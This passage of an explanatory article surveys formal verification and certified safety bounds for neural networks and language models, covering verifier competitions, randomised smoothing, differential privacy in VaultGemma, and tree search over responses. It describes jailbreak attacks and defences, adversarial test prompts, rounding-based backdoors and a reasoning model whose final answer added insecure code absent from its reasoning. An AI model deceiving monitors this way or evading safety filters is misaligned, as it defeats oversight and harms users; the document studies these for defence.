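| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
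| Classifiers trained for provability | not listed | image pixels | 38 of 60 | 6 minutes on average |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |

The aircraft networks show the progress since 2017 best. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems, including the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time, and none of the problems took more than two minutes. (The hardware was also much faster.)

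Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. The number of units that could be either positive or negative within the region matters more, because a unit whose sign is fixed needs no relaxation and no split. One benchmark rewrites existing networks so that more of their units could take either sign, which makes the proof harder without changing the function the network computes.

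Networks can also be made easier to verify. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that a network always has a close approximation for which interval bounds are good enough, though constructing it probably takes exponential time. In practice, developers train networks to be easier to verify, which makes them less accurate. The competition's image classifiers trained this way reach about 84 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, when the training allows for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. For 66 per cent of the test images, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and that no such change would alter it. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy falls to 57 per cent and the proven share to 35 per cent.

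Memory is another limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work across two GPUs. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU, but for deeper networks it required the looser interval bounds described above. Splitting only the storage of the weights cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and left every bound identical to the last bit.

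Neither technique helps much with branch and bound, because slopes take up most of the memory. The verifier stores a slope for every undecided unit in every open case. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. A transformer with 75,000 parameters needed about a gigabyte on each GPU, more than 3,000 times the size of its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing up the slopes is the next step. That would allow larger networks, but a language model with 7 billion parameters is still about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and at least 90,000 times the size of the vision transformers in the table. Developers who need guarantees for big networks now usually accept weaker ones, such as those obtained by adding random noise to the input.

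### Why transformers are harder

Language models are hard to prove things about because of their architecture as well as their size. Nearly all of them are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then repeatedly mix information between positions in the text. The mixing step, attention, computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of a third set of numbers, which also depend on the input.

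Attention is not piecewise linear. Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear, but no finite number of splits makes a product of two varying quantities linear. Verifiers can still bound attention, but the ranges lose information in the same way as before. Suppose a position attends to two others, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be between 0.12 and 0.88. If the value at both positions is exactly 1, the weighted average must be 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval bounds ignore this constraint and allow both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, so they put the average between 0.24 and 1.76. This error can compound because a language model repeats the step in dozens of layers.

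The vision transformers in the table are simplified to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound. They label only about 60 per cent of images correctly, and the proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel. The 61.5 per cent success rate understates what verifiers can do with these models, though, because the designers had already removed the images for which a proof was easy or a simple attack succeeded.

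Text adds a difficulty because a word like "bomb" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A benchmark called safeNLP shows how researchers deal with this. It uses two small classifiers, one meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and another that handles medical queries. The designers took each relevant sentence, generated misspellings and paraphrases of it, used an existing language model to convert them all into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box that contained the points. The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

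Two verifiers settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample is a point in the box, but there may be no sentence that maps to it. A proof covers the whole box, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it. Each proof also applies only to the classifier, which has two layers and about 4,000 parameters. The much larger model that turns sentences into points is part of the trusted base. The designers suggest using verified classifiers like these as filters in front of a larger system, which seems reasonable as long as nobody takes the guarantee to apply to sentences.

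Prompts are also long. If each token has 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives the verifier about 4 million inputs to bound, and each attention head in every layer may compute up to a million scores. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the network. Removing the limit on length can make verification undecidable again. Bollig covers this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence of any length one item at a time. No single algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one sequence.

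### What robustness leaves out

Even if someone scaled these methods up to a full language model, it would not be obvious what to prove. Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness, which means that the network assigns a picture's known correct label to every picture within a small distance of it. This covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 255. If every value can move up or down by one, the region contains at most 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or about one in 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ of all possible pictures. Proofs for 10,000 test images would still cover almost none of them.

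For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a proof that small changes to the embeddings of a given prompt leave the next token unchanged. Such a proof could hold for a model that reliably helps build a weapon as well as for one that reliably refuses, because robustness means only that nearby inputs get the same treatment. Someone must still judge, for each prompt, whether that treatment is acceptable. People who try to misuse a model can also rewrite the prompt completely, which takes it outside the region the proof covers.

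The aircraft properties were different. "If another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, turn hard right" is a rule for the network's behavior in every such encounter. Researchers could write it down because the network has five inputs, each with a fixed physical meaning, so "near" and "from the left" are ranges of numbers. Another benchmark in the competition includes properties that must hold throughout a controlled machine's whole range of states, not just near some examples. Three verifiers settled all 12 of its problems, which involve networks with two to six inputs. Nobody has found input ranges that separate requests for dangerous help from all other prompts.

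### Valid proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The deployed network rounds, so its output may differ from that of the exact function in the proof. The verifier also rounds, so it may compute a bound as 1 when it should be 1.0000001.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Some newer tools handle rounding better. PyRAT's developers say that the bounds of their tool, which came third in 2026, allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But α,β-CROWN and most of the other leading verifiers run on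 GPUs with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

Allowing for rounding errors in the verifier does not account for rounding errors in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues exploited this gap with networks that behave differently in a chosen environment. A developer can protect an ordinary proof by proving a stricter limit than necessary. The margin has to exceed the largest rounding error that could occur on the machine that will run the network, and the developer has to prove that it does.

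The competition's organisers faced a version of this problem when judging disputes. Until 2026 they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of a problem by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. Counterexamples must now lie strictly inside the region, and the organisers run each one through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle them, because the standard program also rounds.

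### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers are also large programs with bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 entrants incurred that penalty in 2026. One of the eight, an early prototype, accounted for 955 of the errors because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks do not find.

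Benchmarks without such traps are weaker evidence than they look. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this, but a program that always printed "proved" would have got the same score, because the designers had removed the images with easily found counterexamples and no other entrant produced a counterexample for the rest. Another entrant, SobolBox, got full marks on two benchmarks although it isn't designed to be sound. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says that such results are not proofs.

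One response is to verify the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the central part of VERAPAK, a program that cuts an input region into boxes, passes each box to another verifier and cuts up any box that comes back as "unknown". If the cutting procedure lost a box, VERAPAK could declare a region safe without examining all of it. The researchers modelled the procedure in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. They proved that cutting each of M dimensions into d parts produces exactly dᴹ boxes, that every box lies inside the original region, that no two overlap, and that their volumes add up to that of the region. For example, cutting a 10 by 8 rectangle into four along each side gives 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. The model has about 100 lines of logic and 300 lines of supporting proof, and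 Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

They also proved that the cutting eventually stops. Unlike real numbers, computer numbers cannot be halved forever, and the proof uses the smallest gap that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. For an image with 784 pixels, each with a range of 1, halving can continue for at most 784 × 149 = 116,816 rounds. The program therefore cannot loop forever, but the number of boxes could double in every round, so in practice the time limit stops it.

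The proof leaves much in the trusted base. It assumes that the verifiers that VERAPAK passes its boxes to are sound, and that a sorting function from NumPy, a standard Python library, works as documented. Most importantly, it covers only the Dafny model, which uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK itself is a Python program that rounds. To connect the two, Davis and colleagues ran the Python functions on 100,000 randomly generated regions and checked each result against the proved properties. They found no violations, but the checks had to allow differences of up to about one part in 10,000 because rounding would otherwise have made them fail constantly.

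That tolerance matters because the procedure calculates the top of each box by adding one width to the bottom, but calculates the bottom of the next box by a separate multiplication. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten parts this way in 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. No 64-bit number lies between these two, so this gap is harmless. But the tests would also have passed a wider gap, which could in principle contain a counterexample.

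Alternatively, the verifier can produce a certificate that others can check, so nobody has to trust the verifier. To certify that no counterexample exists, the verifier has to record the cases and why each one is impossible. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, a certificate that y is at most 1 would split the cases at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, then y = x and x ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x and −x ≤ 1, which also contradicts y > 1. In a real network each case may involve thousands of inequalities, and the certificate supplies a multiplier for each, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, so it is practical to use exact fractions.

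Davis and colleagues cite a checker of this kind for the verifier Marabou, whose developers used a reasoning system called Imandra to prove the checker itself correct. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require certificates for every claimed proof. One difficulty is the size of the certificates. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to check a single property of 41 small aircraft networks, and a certificate would have to cover all the resulting cases.

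Certificates are becoming more necessary as AI systems start to write verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came a close second in the 2026 competition. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck and at least one from the winner. This is encouraging, but a certificate for each proof would be stronger evidence than test results. The certificate would still apply only to the network computed with exact numbers. The deployed system rounds its numbers, so anyone relying on the certificate for that system would also need a separate argument about rounding.

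## Guarantees obtained by adding noise

Verifiers scale poorly to large networks because they have to follow the computation through every layer. Two other methods avoid this by adding random noise, one to the inputs of a trained network and the other to the training process. The proofs rely on the noise's mathematical properties, which are simple and known in advance, so they work the same way for a network of any size.

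### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. Given a picture x, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to x barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much either. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how large a change g can withstand. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and f gives the noisy copies the winning label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every picture closer to x than

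R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, after those values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −2.33, so R is about 1.16. Changing one pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 of them by 8 each, produces a distance of about 1.

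The proof considers the worst f consistent with the known probabilities. With two labels, this f separates the pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so the change moves the noisy copies straight towards the wrong side. After a change of length d, the winning label's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.63, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to one half. Every other f with the same p_A gives the winning label at least this probability, so the guarantee holds without further information about f. No method can guarantee a larger radius without such information.

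Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method has to estimate it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues set this chance at 0.1 per cent and ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. With σ = 0.5, if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies justify a radius of 1.23 and 100,000 justify 1.91.

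Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, because f has to classify pictures with heavy noise added. With the best setting for a radius of 0.5, g labelled 67 per cent of the ImageNet pictures correctly, and 49 per cent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. The guarantee applies only to g, so the deployed system has to run the vote for every input, with noise that an attacker cannot predict. A vote with 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close, g abstains, and an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to force an abstention.

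Later certificates need less computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 noisy copies of each picture and certifies correct labels for 56 per cent of ImageNet pictures, though only at a radius of 0.14. It cites 35 per cent for a method that analyses the weights of a different network. It also proposes a quick check on a single noisy copy, set so that on average at most 5 per cent of inputs pass it when an attacker has changed their label. This cuts the total to 51 runs per picture but gives up the guarantee for each picture.

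### Smoothing prompts

Normally distributed noise can't be added to words, so researchers delete, mask or replace tokens at random. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts. Two texts that differ by a few words often become identical once enough words are deleted, so certificates based on deletion also cover insertions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues obtained such certificates for classifiers that detect spam, unreliable news and the sentiment of reviews, running each classifier 5,000 times per text.

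In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to safety detectors, including one made by instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o to recognise harmful requests. In one version, they mask each token with probability β and measure the share of masked copies that the detector flags. If an attacker substitutes d tokens, the original and altered prompts produce the same copies only when all d positions are masked, which happens with probability βᵈ. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the other copies of the altered prompt. So even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the method guarantees only that it will flag at least a share βᵈ of the altered copies. With β = 0.1, this share is 10 per cent for one substitution, 1 per cent for two and 0.1 per cent for three.

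Chen and colleagues treat a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046 per cent of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, because a majority vote would certify nothing. With this threshold and a million copies per prompt, they certified the GPT-4o detector on 50 harmful requests against an average of 2.00 substitutions with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. In a test on a few representative cases, the average fell to zero when they raised the threshold to 10 per cent. They chose the low threshold by trying it on harmless prompts, but did not separately measure how many harmless prompts it would block in general use.

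A much larger radius would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues judged that removing about three well-chosen tokens makes one of these requests harmless, on average. A detector that was right about every prompt would have to change its answer then, so its radius could be only about two. But a harmful paraphrase can easily fall outside the radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for measuring changes in meaning.

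Filters that read pictures as well as text need a joint certificate, because an attacker can change both at once. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived one in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* and tested it on memes whose picture and caption are each acceptable alone but not together. On 100 memes for which at least one of their methods could certify something, the joint certificate covered an average of about three tokens added to the end of the caption. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average was 0.33. Each certificate took about 500 seconds to compute on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU.

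All of these certificates are for classifiers. *SmoothLLM* (2023) extends the vote to a chat model by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the copies get past the model's safety training. If each altered copy defeats an attack with probability 0.8, most of 11 copies will do so with probability 0.988. But the certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by letting a small fraction of the altered attacks succeed, but someone still has to supply that fraction, including for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

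A simpler method, which needs no noise, protects against text added at the end of a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a filter that checks the prompt and every version of it with up to d tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the longer prompt at least as often as it catches the original. Checking the shortened versions also causes more false alarms. For example, the filter might block "How do I kill a background process?" because "How do I kill" looks harmful.

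### Limiting the influence of a training record

Cohen and colleagues trace the first guarantee for smoothing to a method called PixelDP, which took its mathematics from differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in its data. For a language model the computation is training, and the result is the weights. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

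P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference the record can make. Setting ε = 2 gives a real limit, but not a very strict one, since e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain record would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing a phone number, including the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 per cent, plus δ. If someone initially thinks the record is equally likely to have been in the data or not, then, leaving δ aside, nothing they learn from the model can make them more than 88 per cent sure that it was.

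Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It then adjusts the weights using the average gradient. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) makes two changes to protect privacy. It first clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than some length C to length C, so no example can shift the total by more than C. It then adds normally distributed noise in proportion to C, which partly hides whether any one example was in the batch. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps. Later processing of the result cannot weaken the guarantee, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) notes.

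### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and released its weights in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of text, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61C, less than the most that one sequence could contribute. Much of the protection comes from choosing the sequences for each step at random. The data set has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being used in a given step. δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. A procedure that published each sequence with probability δ, and so about one or two in total, could still meet the definition, but noise of this kind does not fail in that way.

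The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones combined. The training data can include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record. Applying the definition once for each of seven copies gives a factor of 7.4⁷, or about 1.2 million, which is hardly any protection. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The first claim is somewhat stronger than an ε of 2 alone can support.

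The VaultGemma Team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested sometimes did. But most of these samples probably appeared only once in the data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences, but it shows how much the protection depends on what counts as a record.

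Privacy also reduced the model's quality considerably. VaultGemma correctly answered 11 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40 per cent for the non-private Gemma 3 1B and 6 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, released in 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, VaultGemma scored 39 per cent, below both Gemma 3 (61 per cent) and GPT-2 (48 per cent). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent, about the same as GPT-2 and well below Gemma 3's 50.4 per cent. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy probably explains only part of the gap.

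That 2026 study still used the 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Some of Google's later work concerns fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a way to fine-tune Gemma models privately on a company's own data. This costs less than private training from the start but protects only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma Team warn that the model may already have memorised personal information from its original training.

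An outsider cannot confirm VaultGemma's guarantee from its weights, because the proof is about how Google trained the model. Relying on the guarantee means trusting, among other things, the code that selected the batches, clipped the gradients and generated the noise. Extracting a unique training sequence from the model would be evidence of a mistake in that code, but failing to extract one would not prove that the code was correct.

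### Sensitivity and capability

None of these proofs require understanding how a network works, because they concern only how much an output changes when an input does, or how much a model changes when a training record does. Like robustness proofs based on the weights, they hold whether the outputs are good or bad. For example, a filter that called every prompt safe would have an unlimited certified radius, and a differentially private model can output instructions for making a poison if enough of its training texts contain them.

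Differential privacy does limit capabilities, but only those that a model owes to a single training sequence. VaultGemma's guarantee holds however someone tries to elicit such a capability, even by further training, because later processing cannot weaken it as long as nobody supplies the protected sequence again. If ten sequences describe a dangerous technique, the guarantee already allows them to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 500 million, and most dangerous skills probably draw on far more text than that.

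## Bounding how often a language model gives a forbidden answer

Certificates based on noise limit how much an output can change, but developers often want to limit something more direct, such as the probability that a model answers a certain prompt with someone's private email address. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so the exact chance of a forbidden answer is the total probability of all the forbidden responses. There are too many responses to add up all their probabilities, but a verifier can add up those of the most probable responses and put limits on the rest.

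### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token and multiplies the probability of the text so far by the probability of that token. A path ends when the model generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a verifier of the same name that explores this tree. It needs the model's next-token probabilities and a checker, which is a deterministic program that decides whether a response meets the specification. At the start, all the probability is unresolved. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and divides the text's probability among all the possible next tokens. If the text is a complete response, BEAVER runs the checker and records the probability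 as satisfying or violating. Let S, V and U be the satisfying, violating and unresolved totals, which always add up to 1. The chance P of a satisfying answer then obeys

S ≤ P ≤ S + U = 1 − V

Suppose a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder, and the specification forbids any response containing "rm", the command that deletes files. In its first run, the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "rm" 0.30 and all other tokens a total of 0.10. BEAVER expands "ls" by running the model again, and the response ends there with probability 0.9. The complete response "ls", which the checker accepts, therefore has a probability of 0.54. A response that starts with "rm" breaks the rule however it continues, so BEAVER records 0.30 as violating. The remaining 0.16 consists of longer commands that start with "ls" (0.06) and responses that start with other tokens (0.10). P, the probability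 that a response satisfies the rule, is between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on how much of that 0.16 satisfies it. Two runs of the model are therefore enough to show that the chance of a forbidden answer is between 0.30 and 0.46.

The bounds are sound after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Each possible response either has been classified by BEAVER or continues exactly one unresolved text. The continuations of a text have the same total probability as the text. The lower bound counts only responses that the checker has accepted, and the upper bound leaves out only responses that break the rule. Expanding an unfinished text changes neither bound, and classifying a response can only bring them closer together. To save memory, BEAVER does not follow very improbable tokens, but it still counts their probability as unresolved.

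Expanding the most probable text first is also the most efficient approach. Wadhwa and colleagues set a tolerance ε and stop when no unresolved text has a probability above ε. Any verifier that searches the tree under this stopping rule must expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so BEAVER reaches all of these texts first and expands no others. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any one length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search takes fewer than 32,000 runs of the model, whatever its size.

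### Results on five models

In the latest version of the paper, from late 2026, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. For privacy, the prompt contains five names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails, and a request for a sixth person's address. The checker rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 real addresses. For secure code, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure, and the checker looks for known insecure patterns. For toxicity, the model completes a sentence and the checker is Detoxify, a trained classifier. Every prompt also includes instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

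A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a violation is above 10 per cent and as safe otherwise. The table adds up the verdicts for all five models, with 300 prompts per model for each task.

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
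| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On secure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods gave almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The figure of 7.6 should be interpreted carefully because the sampling verifier also has to give a certain answer. It draws whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so if a toxic reply has thousands of slightly different versions, it must find them one by one. But its budget of 2,500 runs allows at least 78 responses, and if 50 of those were toxic, an ordinary confidence interval would put the violation rate far above 10 per cent. Someone who accepts a small chance of error can therefore settle many of these prompts by plain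 sampling.

When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run on the same 300 prompts, three to six verdicts changed because the software that runs the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The main results also apply only to sampling at temperature 1, where the software uses the model's probabilities unaltered. Narrower settings concentrate the probability on fewer responses, which makes the search easier. For the smallest model on secure code, a typical set of such settings reduced the number of undecided prompts from 144 to 9. A company that runs its own model can fix the settings and verify the model under them, but anyone who downloads open weights can change them.

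### Why long responses stay unresolved

BEAVER left almost half of the secure-code prompts undecided, although the responses were at most 32 tokens long. Longer responses are much harder to bound. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.95 at every step, its most probable 32-token response has a probability of 0.19, but its most probable 500-token response has a probability of about 7 in a trillion. With ε = 0.001, the search would stop after about 135 tokens without completing a response, so the lower bound would still be zero. BEAVER might still prove such a prompt risky, because some violations appear early in a response, but it could not prove the prompt safe.

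More computing time reduces the unresolved share only slowly. On the smallest model's secure-code prompts, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs and cut the average unresolved share from 39 to 15 per cent.

Harmless answers such as refusals are especially hard to certify because they can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable. Wadhwa and colleagues tried BEAVER on the answers that a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, gives after its chain of thought. On toxic prompts, 301 of the sampled chains ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified the answer as safe after only one of them and as risky after nine. On secure code, 164 chains contained a draft that passed the checker, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer then added it, so someone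 who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but it works for responses of any length and needs only black-box access. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k failures in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. With 145 failures in 300 trials, for example, the interval runs from 42.6 to 54.1 per cent.

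Wadhwa and colleagues combined this interval with BEAVER to cover whole distributions of prompts. For each task, they drew 300 prompts at random from thousands of combinations of a request and an adversarial instruction. BEAVER certified 145 of the privacy prompts risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B, so with 95 per cent confidence at least 42.6 per cent of the combinations are risky. All five models were risky on at least 42 per cent. The upper end of the interval leaves out undecided prompts, some of which may be risky, so an upper limit on the true share has to come from the prompts certified safe. Gemma had 151 of these, so by the same formula at least 44.5 per cent of the combinations are safe and at most 55.5 per cent are risky.

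*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the interval to multi-turn conversations. Its framework, C3LLM, links harmful and seemingly innocent questions on related topics into a graph and draws random sequences of questions from it. In one version, the next question tends to move closer to a harmful goal if the model has just answered and further away if it has refused, much as a patient attacker would. Another model checks whether any reply reveals the forbidden information. For the worst of the 2025 models tested, the lower end of the interval reached 70 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best.

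Wang and colleagues write that a lower bound of 0.4 implies that at least 40 per cent of the possible sequences can cause a catastrophic reply. That would follow if every sequence were equally likely, but their adaptive attacker favours some over others.

Guarantees for single turns also weaken quickly over a conversation. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that all replies in a 50-turn conversation are safe is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by using regularities in how conversations develop.

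The choice of distribution deserves at least as much scrutiny as the interval, but it is often hidden in testing code. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying it. A Lumos program describes a graph of scenarios, a way to draw random prompts from it, the condition that responses must meet and the statistical method, so an outsider can read what the certificate covers. Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to show that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gave wrong or unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time for right turns in the rain.

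To keep trials independent, Lumos starts each one from the same state and requires that any external tool, including a model acting as judge, keep no memory between trials and stay unchanged during the test. The model under test must also stay the same, so a provider that updates it without notice during the test would invalidate the certificate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, take a different approach to rare violations. They search the tree of responses for forbidden ones and add up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the chance of harm with no statistical error. They choose where to search by comparing the model's internal activations with a direction typical of harmful replies. A poorly chosen direction makes the search less productive, but the bound remains valid.

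In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive, and a simple checker looked for the names of three chemicals. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave an interval for the harm rate of zero to about 5 per cent. The search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million. Some of the other bounds are too small to matter, including one of about 4 × 10⁻³⁴.

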